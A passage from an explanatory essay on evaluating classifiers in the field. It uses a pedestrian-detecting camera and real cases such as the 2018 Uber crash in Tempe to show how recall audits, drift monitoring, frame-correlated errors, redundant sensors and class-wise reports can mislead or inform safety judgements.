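| 3 or more | 5% | 150 or more | 0.29 or less |

The audit's most likely result is thus an estimated recall of 1.0, even though the camera misses two people in five. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 2,000 frames only shows that the collection contains fewer than about 150 misses, so recall could be as low as 0.29. The labellers would have to check about 36,000 of the 100,000 frames to estimate recall to within about 0.10.

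The labellers can find more misses by checking a larger share of the frames where a miss is most likely. The camera gives every frame a "person" score, and many of the frames with missed people will have scored just below the threshold. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged frames have such scores and contain 30 of the 40 missed people. If the labellers check 400 of these frames and 1,600 of the other 97,789, they can expect to find about six misses instead of 0.8.

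Simply scaling up those six would be wrong, because the sample favours frames with people in them. It would give an estimate of about 308 missed people. The labellers have to weight each miss by how likely they were to find it:

estimated number missed = Σ 1/qᵢ

The sum is over the misses they find, and qᵢ is the chance that they selected frame i for checking. A miss in the high-scoring group has a 1 in 5 chance of selection, so it counts as five people when found and as one on average. A miss in the other group counts as about 61 when found. The expected total is the true 40 even if the scores are bad, though bad scores make the estimate noisier.

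This works only if every unflagged frame has some chance of being selected. If the labellers checked only the 2,000 high-scoring frames, they would find 30 misses and report a recall of 60/90, or 0.67. They would not find the ten people whom the camera classified as a clear path with high confidence.

A second sensor can help to find those ten. A thermal camera beside the first one might mark 500 of the unflagged frames as containing something warm, including 36 of the 40 missed people. The labellers check all 500, plus 1,500 of the rest at random. The table compares the three plans, each with 2,000 frames to label:

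| Frames checked | Misses found on average | Standard error of the estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.8 | 44 |
| By score | 6.2 | 27 |
| With a thermal camera | 36.1 | 16 |

A standard error of 16 on an estimate of 40 is still large, and nearly all of it comes from the four people whom both cameras missed. The labellers will usually find none of the four and report 36 misses. Occasionally they will find one and report about 102. (The number missed is unbiased in all three plans, but recall is a ratio and isn't. In the random audit, estimated recall averages 0.71, although the true value is 0.60.)

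The thermal camera also allows a simpler estimate of the first camera's recall. If the thermal camera detects 90 of the 100 people, and the first camera found 54 of those 90, the estimate is 54/90 = 0.60, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.70. This doesn't require knowing how many people there were. But it assumes that the thermal camera is equally good at detecting the people the first camera found and the people it missed. Parked cars break this assumption because they hide people from both cameras. If they hid another 40 people, the true recall would be 60/140, or 0.43, but the estimate would still be 0.60.

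### Staged trials and silent trials

In a staged trial, testers walk past the camera at agreed times, so every pass is a labelled example. Getting 365 passes, enough for an interval about 0.1 wide, would take 365,000 ordinary frames on the quiet road but only a few days with a team of testers. The police could measure recall the same way, by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk through the crowd.

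The result applies only to the people and conditions in the trial. Adults who know that they are being tested may walk upright in the middle of the path, while the public includes children, wheelchair users and people carrying umbrellas. The operators can stage each of these cases separately and weight its recall by how common the case is on that road. They can't use a staged trial to predict the number of false alarms, which depends on everything else that passes the camera, but they can get that number from the alarms in ordinary use.

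A silent trial tests a new classifier on real inputs without the risk of acting on its answers. The new version runs beside the existing system and receives the same inputs, but its answers only go into a log. This is also the fairest time to collect outcomes, because nobody acts on the new classifier's alarms, so they can't change what happens. If a live sepsis alarm leads a doctor to treat a patient who then stays well, the alarm may look false in the records.

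Silent trials are especially good for comparing two classifiers, because the labellers only need to check the frames on which the two disagree. If the rival found 20 people whom the camera missed, and missed 10 whom the camera found, it found 10 more people than the camera did. The labellers then know that the rival has the higher recall, but they can't calculate either classifier's recall because they haven't counted the people both missed.

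A silent trial doesn't test what happens after an alarm. In Baltimore County, it would have revealed the false gun alert but not the failure to act on its cancellation.

### A few labels and many predictions

Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with predictions for all the frames. To estimate the share of frames that show a person, it starts from the average prediction and corrects it by the average error in the labelled sample:

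estimated share = average prediction on all frames + average of (label − prediction) on the labelled frames

Labels and predictions are 1 for a person and 0 otherwise. If the labelled frames are a random sample of all the frames, the second term cancels the bias of the first on average. The predictions can therefore come from any model, even a poor one, but better predictions leave smaller errors to correct, which makes the estimate more precise.

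For a rare class, the camera's predictions are too poor to help much. With 2,000 random labels alone, the estimated number of people in the 100,000 frames has a standard error of about 70 around the true 100. Adding the camera's predictions raises the standard error to 97. The camera is wrong on 191 frames and only 100 show a person, so its errors are harder to estimate from a sample than the number of people. A refinement of the method gives poor predictions less weight. With the best weight, about 0.28, the standard error is 64, which is only slightly better than using the labels alone.

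A stronger model would reduce the standard error more. The operators could store the frames and process them overnight with a model that is too slow for live use. If that model finds 95 of the 100 people and raises 5 false alarms, the standard error drops to 22. The camera found 60 people, so an estimated total of 78 to 122 gives a recall between 0.49 and 0.77.

That range is less reliable than it looks, because about 82% of random samples of 2,000 frames would contain none of the slow model's ten errors. For those samples, the usual formula would give a standard error of zero, as the Wald formula does for a test with no misses. The labellers can reduce this problem by sampling more heavily where the camera and the slow model disagree, using the same weights as before.

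Where people are common, the camera's ordinary predictions are good enough. Outside the railway station, where 20% of frames show a person, using these predictions makes 2,000 labels about as informative as 4,000 labels alone.

### Estimates without any labels

Some methods use no field labels. The simplest averages the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer, over the field frames. If those probabilities are calibrated, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and the average equals the classifier's accuracy on those frames.

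Neural networks are usually overconfident, so developers adjust the probabilities first. In temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. If the camera's average confidence on its validation data were 0.995 and its accuracy 0.982, they would raise T until the average confidence fell to 0.982. They then use the same T in the field.

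Using one T for all classes can give the right estimate of overall accuracy but the wrong estimate for each class. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, explain that a network trained on imbalanced data often mistakes rare classes for common ones but seldom does the reverse. It therefore tends to be overconfident about the common classes and underconfident about the rare ones, and applying the same correction to every class can widen the gap between them.

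Li and colleagues' October 2026 tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class and combines several measures of confidence. It estimates recall, precision and F1 as well as accuracy. In six tasks with 6,572 test settings, its estimation error was 43% lower than that of earlier methods in real-world classification, and less than half as large in segmentation. Li and colleagues mainly considered changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner.

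The camera shows why recall for a rare class is the hardest of these to estimate. With a calibrated probability pᵢ that frame i shows a person,

estimated precision = average pᵢ over the flagged frames

estimated recall = Σ pᵢ over the flagged frames / Σ pᵢ over all frames

On the quiet road, the probabilities should add up to 60 over the flagged frames and 40 over the 99,789 others, an average of 0.04% per unflagged frame. If the camera gave the unflagged frames an average of 0.08%, the estimated number of missed people would double and the estimated recall would fall from 0.60 to 0.43. Developers can't verify probabilities this small on a test set with 100 people. Precision is easier to estimate because it depends on probabilities around 28%, which the operators can compare with checked alarms.

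### Testing for an acceptable loss

Operators may only need to know whether a classifier has become unacceptably worse. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, turn this into a hypothesis test. The developers first use a separate labelled dataset to train a small model that estimates the probability that each answer is correct, from signals such as the classifier's confidence. They apply it to the labelled test data and to the unlabelled field data, and compare the two averages, μ_test and μ_field. They also choose a margin m, the largest drop in accuracy they would accept. The null hypothesis is that the drop is larger:

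H₀: μ_field < μ_test − m

The filter returns "suitable" if the data reject this hypothesis and "inconclusive" otherwise. A field sample too small to show anything therefore leads to "inconclusive", whereas an ordinary test for a difference, which assumes that nothing has changed, would count such a sample in the classifier's favour.

Pouget and colleagues ran 29,000 experiments on three of the *WILDS* datasets. On the satellite images, the filter detected losses of more than 3% with 100% accuracy. But a margin on overall accuracy barely protects the camera's rare class, people. If the camera stopped finding them altogether, its accuracy on the quiet road would fall by only 0.0006, so with a margin of 0.03 the filter could correctly return "suitable" for a camera with zero recall. The operators would need a similar test for recall, and that test would depend on the same tiny probabilities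 as before.

### When the inputs stay the same and the answers change

All label-free methods have a limit that better calibration can't remove. They estimate performance from the unlabelled frames, the classifier's outputs and the old labelled data, so two situations that share all of these get the same estimate. The true labels can still differ between the two, and if performance differs as a result, the estimate is wrong in at least one of them.

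The operators' decision to count cyclists as people is an example. Suppose the 100,000 frames contain 50 cyclists, and the camera classifies them all as vehicles. The decision lowers the camera's recall for people from 60/100 to 60/150, or 0.40. It doesn't change the images or the scores, so every label-free estimate stays the same.

Label-free methods therefore need an assumption about what has changed. Correcting for label shift assumes that each class still looks the same. Confidence-based methods assume that a given score still means the same chance of being right. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that, without assumptions about how the field differs from the test, one cannot in practice ensure that the estimated probabilities of correctness are calibrated in the field. They suggest regular quality checks and an adjusted margin. Checking calibration in the field takes some labels.

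### Has the world changed, or the equipment?

A change in the inputs can also have more than one cause. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If the recorded activity of many users drops, the users may be losing interest, and more of them will leave. Or a fault in the data pipeline may have replaced their activity with zeros, in which case they are as loyal as before and only the model's inputs are wrong.

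Two standard methods make opposite assumptions about such a shift. Importance weighting gives more weight to the labelled past users who resemble the current ones, which is right if the population has changed. The other method, based on optimal transport, matches current records to past ones and keeps the past labels, which is right if only the recording has changed. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured the average error in the estimated F1:

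| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption held, but otherwise did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. When both causes were present, neither method did better than assuming that nothing had changed.

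Leest and colleagues propose monitoring the pipeline itself, so that engineers know which faults are occurring. The engineers then reproduce those faults in old labelled data, reweight the data to match the current population, and run the model on it to estimate current performance. In experiments with simulated faults in real datasets, separating pipeline faults from population changes generally improved the estimates. The method can also show how much performance a repair would recover, which is useful because the size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm. For example, a short delay in updating one input may do much more harm than losing a whole group of inputs.

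The same approach would suit the camera. If its frames become darker in November, either the days are shorter or the lens is dirty. A reference photograph of a fixed target could show which. If the lens is dirty, it needs cleaning, and the developers could measure recall on labelled test images darkened and blurred to match the affected frames. If the days are shorter, they could give more weight to the labelled images taken at night when measuring recall, and they may need a new training set.

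### How long a monitor takes to detect a loss

In *Available Guardrails* (September 2026), Priye, Wang and colleagues tested what happens to an accuracy guarantee after the data change. Their classifiers abstain unless they are confident enough. The developers use labelled data to certify that at least 90% of the answers in each group are right. In one experiment, the inputs were text requests to an assistant, including some for things it could not do.

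When such out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting the labelled data with the exact new frequencies restored precision to 0.935 but reduced the share of requests the classifier answered to 45.5%. With estimated frequencies, it answered 68.7% at a precision of 0.867, below the certified level.

The researchers also turned a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Reweighting can't help with that kind of shift, because it relies on changes in the inputs. At a severity of 5%, new labels brought precision back to 0.913, but the share of requests answered fell by about half, to 51.7%. At 10%, the procedure could no longer certify any answers. Certification requires many more labels as the true error rate approaches the limit. With 50 groups and a limit of 10%, an 80% chance of certifying a group takes 450 labelled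 answers if its error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic was slow to detect these changes. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time. Such delays are hard to avoid with small samples, because a shift of that size adds only two or three errors among 100 labelled answers, well within ordinary variation. The traffic was text requests, but the arithmetic is the same for images from a camera.

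Labelling random frames takes longer to reveal a drop in recall when the class is rare. Suppose the camera's recall drops from 0.60 to 0.40. Labelled images of about 40 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alert. If the operators label 1 frame in 50 at random, they need two million frames from the quiet road to get those 40 people, which takes 23 days at one frame per second. By then, about 2,000 people will have appeared, and the camera will have missed 400 more of them than it would have before the drop. Where the law requires operators to monitor a system after installation, random checks could meet the wording of the requirement and still detect the problem weeks late. Forty staged passes would produce the same evidence in an afternoon, provided that they reproduce whatever caused the drop.

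## How does an error on one image become a hazard?

Even if operators knew the camera's field recall exactly, they couldn't tell from it alone how often the machine using the camera will hit someone. Recall is measured per image, whereas a collision involves one person over many images. At 10 frames per second, a person in view for one second appears in ten frames.

Suppose the machine fails to brake only if the camera misses the person in all ten frames. If frames were independent, a recall of 0.60 would make the chance of this 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) also treats frames as independent and sets the chance of detecting a person in one frame equal to recall. For the camera, this gives an average of 1.7 frames until the first detection.

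But if the camera never detects 5% of people, perhaps because of their dark coats, the chance that it misses a person in every frame is at least 1 in 20, or 500 times higher. Its recall can still be 0.60 if it detects the other 95% in 63% of their frames.

To see why independence is the optimistic case, give each person their own recall R, with an average of r over all people. If one person's frames are independent once R is fixed, then over k frames

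chance of missing a person throughout = E[(1 − R)ᵏ] ≥ (1 − r)ᵏ

The two sides are equal only if everyone has the same recall. The table shows how far apart they can be when r is 0.60 and k is 10. (The rows with a correlation assume that R follows a beta distribution, a common model for shares that vary.)

| How the misses are spread | People missed in all ten frames |
|---|---|
| Independent frames | 1 in 10,000 |
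| Correlation of 0.1 between frames of one person | 1 in 270 |
| 5% of people always missed, the rest independent | 1 in 20 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between frames of one person | 1 in 9 |
| 40% of people always missed, the rest always found | 2 in 5 |

The correlation that widened the confidence interval for recall therefore has a much larger effect here. With a correlation of 0.5, the camera misses about a thousand times as many people throughout as it would if its errors were independent.

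The share of missed people can also be higher than the share of missed images, which is 40% here. Suppose the 100 test images show two people who wait at the kerb for 30 frames each and eight who run across in 5 frames each. If the camera always detects the two who wait and never detects the eight who run, its recall is 0.60, but it misses eight of the ten people.

### Measuring encounters instead of images

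Detections also have to come early enough. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) point out in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* that a detector that finds an object only in the second half of the frames it appears in can have the same average precision as one that finds it in alternate frames. When they deleted the first five detections of every object from one detector's output, average precision fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while their measure of average delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames.

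Mao and colleagues also compared the detector's delays with those expected if errors were independent from frame to frame. Most delays fitted, but far more objects than expected had extremely long delays. This is direct evidence of the hard cases that make it unsafe to calculate as if errors were independent.

A single detection may not be enough to make a machine brake. Most systems pass detections to a tracker, a program that links them across frames, and many trackers ignore an object until they have detected it several times. If the machine needs four detections in a row, getting them takes 17 frames on average, even if errors are independent from frame to frame. In 58% of encounters, it takes more than ten frames. The time to the first *stable* detection is therefore a better measure than the time to the first detection.

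Once a tracker is following an object, it can bridge short gaps in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Fourteen misses scattered over the approach might do no harm. For this reason, *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception component is safe, defines hazards as sequences of errors. Developers then need an explicit formula that uses frame-level error rates to bound the chance of each hazardous sequence, and the formula may differ between conditions.

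How much a delay matters depends on speed and distance. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure a miss by the hardest braking it would have called for. For a car at speed v and a stationary person at distance R, with a reaction time t, the required braking is

a = v² / [2(R − vt)]

At 10 metres per second, with the person 20 metres away and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the required braking is 2.9 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. If the camera misses the person for ten frames, the distance shrinks to 10 metres and the required braking rises to 7.1 m/s², an emergency stop. After five more missed frames, no car could stop in time.

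### What a false alarm costs

On the quiet road, the camera wrongly reports a person in about 151 of every 100,000 frames, which at 10 frames per second is about 54 frames an hour. If these frames are isolated, a tracker that requires four in a row will remove nearly all of them. If all 54 are consecutive, the machine will brake for more than five seconds when nobody is there, and a driver behind may not expect it. Reports of false alarms per hour should therefore count runs instead of frames, and include the length of each run.

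Kaul and colleagues measure a false alarm by the speed a vehicle would lose by braking for it, which is the alarm's duration multiplied by the average braking required. In one recording, a detector reported a nonexistent object 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking required never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but over the whole alarm it would have slowed the vehicle by 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

Kaul and colleagues would have ranked two of the systems they tested in the wrong order if they had only counted errors. On cars in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, CenterPoint produced 40,172 false tracks and AB3DMOT produced 36,239. But AB3DMOT's false tracks lasted longer, and its total speed loss was about 50% higher. Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for critical errors.

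Even the errors above the thresholds were often harmless. In nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars that the method classed as critical were outside the test car's path. They were included because the method's collision check ignores lanes. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their measures to find errors worth examining, not to replace tests in which the whole system drives.

### When the wrong label matters

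Labelling a person as a vehicle lowers recall for people as much as labelling them as a clear path. In the earlier table, "vehicle" was a much safer mistake because the machine would still brake, but that holds only if the machine treats vehicles and people alike. Many driving systems also use the label to predict where an object will go. People crossing a road move differently from cars, so a system that labels a person as a vehicle may predict their movement wrongly.

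On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructed what the car's software had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
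| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system had her in view for 5.6 seconds but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could no longer detect that she was moving. It treated "other" objects as stationary. When a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that the object would continue along its lane. A steady "pedestrian" label could have led it to predict a crossing from her observed movement.

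The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, travelling at 20 metres per second. By the formula above, braking at about 3 m/s² would have stopped it in time. At 1.2 seconds before the crash, stopping would have required braking at about 11 m/s², more than the car's brakes could deliver on that road.

The software then did nothing for a further second, while the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had programmed this pause for emergencies because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless braking. After the pause, the software still did not brake hard, because its design ruled out emergency braking that could only soften a collision, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

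No table of image-level results would have revealed this. A confusion matrix adds up frames and discards their order, so a label that switches back and forth can produce the same counts as one that changes once, even though it erases the object's history many more times. The rule that erased the history was also in the software that used the classifier's labels, not in the classifier. The system would have done well on a test of whether it had detected *something*, since it tracked her until the impact. Uber's test cars had also driven that route about 50,000 times without exposing the problem.

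### Do safety-weighted scores predict driving better?

Researchers have proposed many scores that give more weight to dangerous errors. The simplest weight nearby objects more heavily than distant ones. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) identifies the zones where an object could lead to a collision, penalises misses there, and accounts for detection time.

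Planner-aware scores go further and feed the detections to a planner, the program that chooses the car's path. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced the planning KL-divergence. The planner gives a probability distribution over the car's future positions, first from the true objects and then from the detected ones. The score adds up the difference between the two distributions over the next few seconds:

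PKL = Σ KL(positions given true objects ‖ positions given detected objects)

An error that leaves the car's plan unchanged adds nothing to the score. But *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) objects that scoring errors this way assumes a bigger change of path has worse consequences. A car that moves over by a metre on an empty road to avoid an object that isn't there changes its plan more than one that passes 30 centimetres too close to a person it failed to detect, even though the second error is more dangerous.

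Researchers tested whether such scores predict collisions by putting several detectors into the same simulated car and letting it drive. The table gives two groups' correlations between scores and collisions, as absolute values. The nuScenes Detection Score combines average precision with the accuracy of each object's position, size, direction and speed.

| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
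|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Average precision weighted towards nearby objects | 0.96 | |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.77 | |
| nuScenes Detection Score combined with a safety score | | 0.93 |

The first column comes from *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023). Weighting by distance helped, but the planner-aware score did worse than plain average precision. The study used only 16 detectors, in eight pairs that each shared a design. Even if we treat all 16 as independent, the 95% interval for the 0.90 runs from 0.74 to 0.97, so the advantage of distance weighting may be chance. Distance weighting also made the score a poorer guide to overall driving, which includes finishing the route.

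The second column is from *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports the correlations from the team's own earlier simulations. Their safety score checks whether the predicted box covers the object as seen from the car and puts it no farther away than it really is. Ordinary scores treat a truck placed two metres too close the same as one placed two metres too far away, although the first error causes early braking and the second can cause a crash.

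They also trained a driving model to attend more to the near side of each object. Averaged over ten training runs, its collision rate on recorded drives fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its score on the standard metric, the nuScenes Detection Score, also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%. A developer who used that score to choose between the two versions would have picked the one with more collisions.

The main objection to scores based on driving outcomes is that they depend on the planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) provides a clear example. Its researchers gave the same detections to two planners in simulated drives of 16 seconds and counted a drive as a success if the car avoided at-fault collisions, leaving the road, breaking traffic rules and stalling. They tested each detector as released and after adapting it to the new car's cameras:

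| Objects given to the planner | Average precision for vehicles | Success with PDM-Closed | Success with Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| Detector A, released | 0.20 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Detector A, adapted | 0.41 | 82.4% | 58.9% |
| Detector B, released | 0.03 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| Detector B, adapted | 0.45 | 79.9% | 60.7% |

Which adapted detector is better depends on the planner. Doubling detector A's average precision helped PDM-Closed but not Diffusion Planner, which drove better with detector B's imperfect output than with the true objects. A score based on Diffusion Planner could therefore count perception errors as improvements. It could also hide a fault, because a planner that happens to ignore people at the kerb will make the same plan whether or not the detector finds them. The fault would appear only when someone updated the planner.

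Another weakness of scoring plans on recorded scenes is that the car's mistakes don't affect the scenes that follow. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that such a score ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as simulated driving did (rank correlation 0.90). But when *Beyond the Benchmark* trained a planner to raise a score of this kind, the score rose from 0.784 to 0.809 while successful simulated drives fell from 84.4% to 78.1%. Each new plan started slightly too fast, which hardly affected the score but added up as the car drove.

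Developers therefore need both recall by distance and class, which shows what the camera misses regardless of the planner, and simulated or real drives, which show how those misses affect a particular machine.

### A second sensor

Engineers often respond to a high miss rate by adding a second sensor. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for separate sensing channels, each able to support safe driving alone. Suppose one channel misses 1 person in 20 throughout an encounter and the other misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, both channels miss only 1 person in 2,000.

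Now suppose that 2% of encounters happen in fog, where the first channel misses half of the people and the second misses 40%. Their overall rates can still be 1 in 20 and 1 in 100, if they do better in clear weather. But both now miss the same person in about 1 encounter in 245, eight times as often as multiplication predicts, and nearly all of those encounters are in fog. In general,

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

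where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between failures. In this example ρ is only 0.17. When failures are rare, the product p₁p₂ is so small that even a weak correlation outweighs it.

Fog is a common cause of failure, a condition that makes several safeguards fail together. Using different sensors removes some common causes. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera while a radar still measures distance correctly. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software faults can freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and that calibration faults can put objects in the wrong place while every sensor appears to be working. Neural networks can also add a common cause. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found correlated errors in small experiments even when the networks used different sources of data,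 though it did not test cameras against radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

The car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, and they detected the woman. All three fed the same software, which predicted her path wrongly. The one separate safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking, was designed to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

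### A human supervisor

Uber's other safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that if she had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

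Suppose a system fails to brake for 1 hazard in 1,000, and an attentive driver would miss 1 in 100. If these failures are independent, both will miss 1 hazard in 100,000. If the driver looks away 34% of the time and misses every hazard that arises then, the rate rises to about 1 in 2,900. This still assumes that her attention doesn't depend on how well the system works. The NTSB describes long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so a driver may be less prepared for a failure when the system rarely fails.

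The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the same combination in two Ford cars in 2024. Both were travelling at more than 70 mph at night, with Ford's BlueCruise system steering and controlling speed, when they hit stationary vehicles. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid them. The conditions were probably beyond what the cars' collision avoidance could handle, and both drivers had stopped paying proper attention. Moments before each crash, a driver ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicles.

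The Fords had a third safeguard, a camera that monitored the driver, but brief glances at the road reset its distraction timer. In Philadelphia, the camera could not distinguish whether the driver was looking at the road or at something held in the same line of sight, such as a phone.

Developers can measure joint failures by testing all the safeguards on the same encounters, including those in fog and at night. The most informative figure is how often the second safeguard fails when the first has failed. In the fog example, the second channel misses 1% of all people but 8% of the people the first channel missed.

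## What should an honest class-wise report contain?

An advertisement for the camera might sum up its test as "98% accuracy, weighted F1 0.98". Both figures are correct, but they would hardly change if the camera stopped recognising people. A safety reviewer could do much more with the following version, which describes the same test. (The details of how the developers collected the images are invented, like the rest of the example.)

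### The camera's report, rewritten

The developers start with the counts, and divide the images of people by light:

| True class | Called clear path | Called vehicle | Called person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 8,910 | 80 | 10 | 9,000 |
| Vehicle | 45 | 850 | 5 | 900 |
| Person, by day | 15 | 9 | 56 | 80 |
| Person, at night | 15 | 1 | 4 | 20 |

They then give the results for each class, with 95% intervals:

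| Class | Images | Independent cases | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 9,000 | 9,000 scenes | 0.990 (0.988–0.992) | 0.992 (0.990–0.993) | 7.5% (6.0–9.3%) |
| Vehicle | 900 | 900 vehicles | 0.944 (0.928–0.958) | 0.904 (0.884–0.921) | 0.99% (0.80–1.2%) |
| Person | 100 | 10 people | 0.60 (0.35–0.81) | 0.80 (0.59–0.91) | 0.15% (0.085–0.25%) |
| Person, by day | 80 | 8 people | 0.70 (0.40–0.89) | | |
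| Person, at night | 20 | 2 people | 0.20 (0.00–0.99) | | |

The last table describes the test itself:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Average | Macro F1 0.87, the mean of the three class F1 scores |
| Threshold | Person score of 0.50, the default, fixed before the test |
| Prevalence of people | 1% of test images; about 0.1% of frames expected on the quiet road |
| Projected precision for people | 0.28 (0.12–0.49) on the quiet road |
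| Slices | Day and night, named before the test |
| Worst slice | People at night: 4 of 20 images, 2 people |
| Collection | 165 hours of summer driving in one city with one camera model; one frame a minute, but ten frames of each person |
| Split | Whole drives held out, on the same streets as the training drives |
| Left out | 40 images of distant or half-hidden people, because the labellers disagreed; 200 unreadable frames |
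| Not tested | Rain, snow, other cities, other cameras, children, wheelchair users |

The report should start with the confusion matrix because reviewers can calculate nearly every other figure from it and weight each mistake by how serious they think it is. The matrix also shows where the dangerous mistakes are. The camera misclassified the person as a clear path in 15 of the 20 night images, but in only 15 of the 80 daytime images.

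People were so rare on the drives that the developers kept ten frames of each one, so the 100 images show only ten people. The intervals are adjusted for this with Anglin's method, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same person. The night images show only two people, too few to show how much recall varies from person to person, and the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.99. The night recall of 0.20 is therefore a reason to film more people at night, but it is useless as an estimate. A reader who saw only "4 of 20" would probably take it for a rough measurement.

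Keeping ten frames of each person also made people about ten times as common in the test as on the drives. Test precision depends on that choice, so the developers also project precision for the road where the camera will work. A reviewer can use the recall and the false positive rate to redo the projection for a different road. Both ranges for precision are cautious because they combine the low end of one of these rates with the high end of the other. The intervals for clear paths and vehicles treat every image as independent, so they are slightly too narrow where the counts include misclassified people.

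A threshold of 0.50 gives a missed person and a false alarm the same weight. If the report says that 0.50 is only the default, a reviewer can ask for results at a lower threshold. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed a short standard document for every released model, suggests that digital versions include a slider for changing the threshold. The report should also give the formula it uses for macro F1, because two formulas share that name.

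If the 40 excluded images of people were counted, recall could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.71. The camera will also produce unreadable frames in use, so the developers should state whether the machine then stops, carries on or treats the frame as clear. The entries on collection and splitting show that the results apply only to new summer drives on familiar streets.

Once the tests are done, writing up the results takes little time, far less than filming enough people at night would. For *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), an employee of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models, taking about 40 minutes on each.

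### Classes with few cases or none

Suppose the developers add a fourth class, cyclist, but the test set has no images of cyclists and the camera never predicts that class. Recall, precision and F1 for cyclists are then all 0/0. If the developers ask scikit-learn to score all four classes, it can count these scores as 0 (the default), count them as 1, or leave them out of the average. The camera's macro F1 is then 0.65, 0.90 or 0.87 respectively, although its predictions are the same.

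A zero in the printed table can therefore be a measurement or a placeholder:

| True cases in the test | Times the classifier gave the answer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Undefined | Undefined |
| None | Some | Undefined | 0, a real result |
| Some | None | 0, a real result | Undefined |

Developers should replace an undefined score with "no cases" or "never predicted", and state which classes the average covers. They should still report real zeros as zeros. The most important figure in the table, for example, was the zero after the bad software update, when the camera found none of 100 people.

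For a class with a handful of cases, counts are clearer than percentages. Finding 2 of 3 cyclists gives an interval of 0.21 to 0.94 for recall, so "67%" suggests more precision than three cases can support. Merging cyclists with vehicles makes a bigger class and is reasonable if the machine treats both alike, but recall for the merged class won't show whether the camera finds cyclists.

### What published guidance asks for

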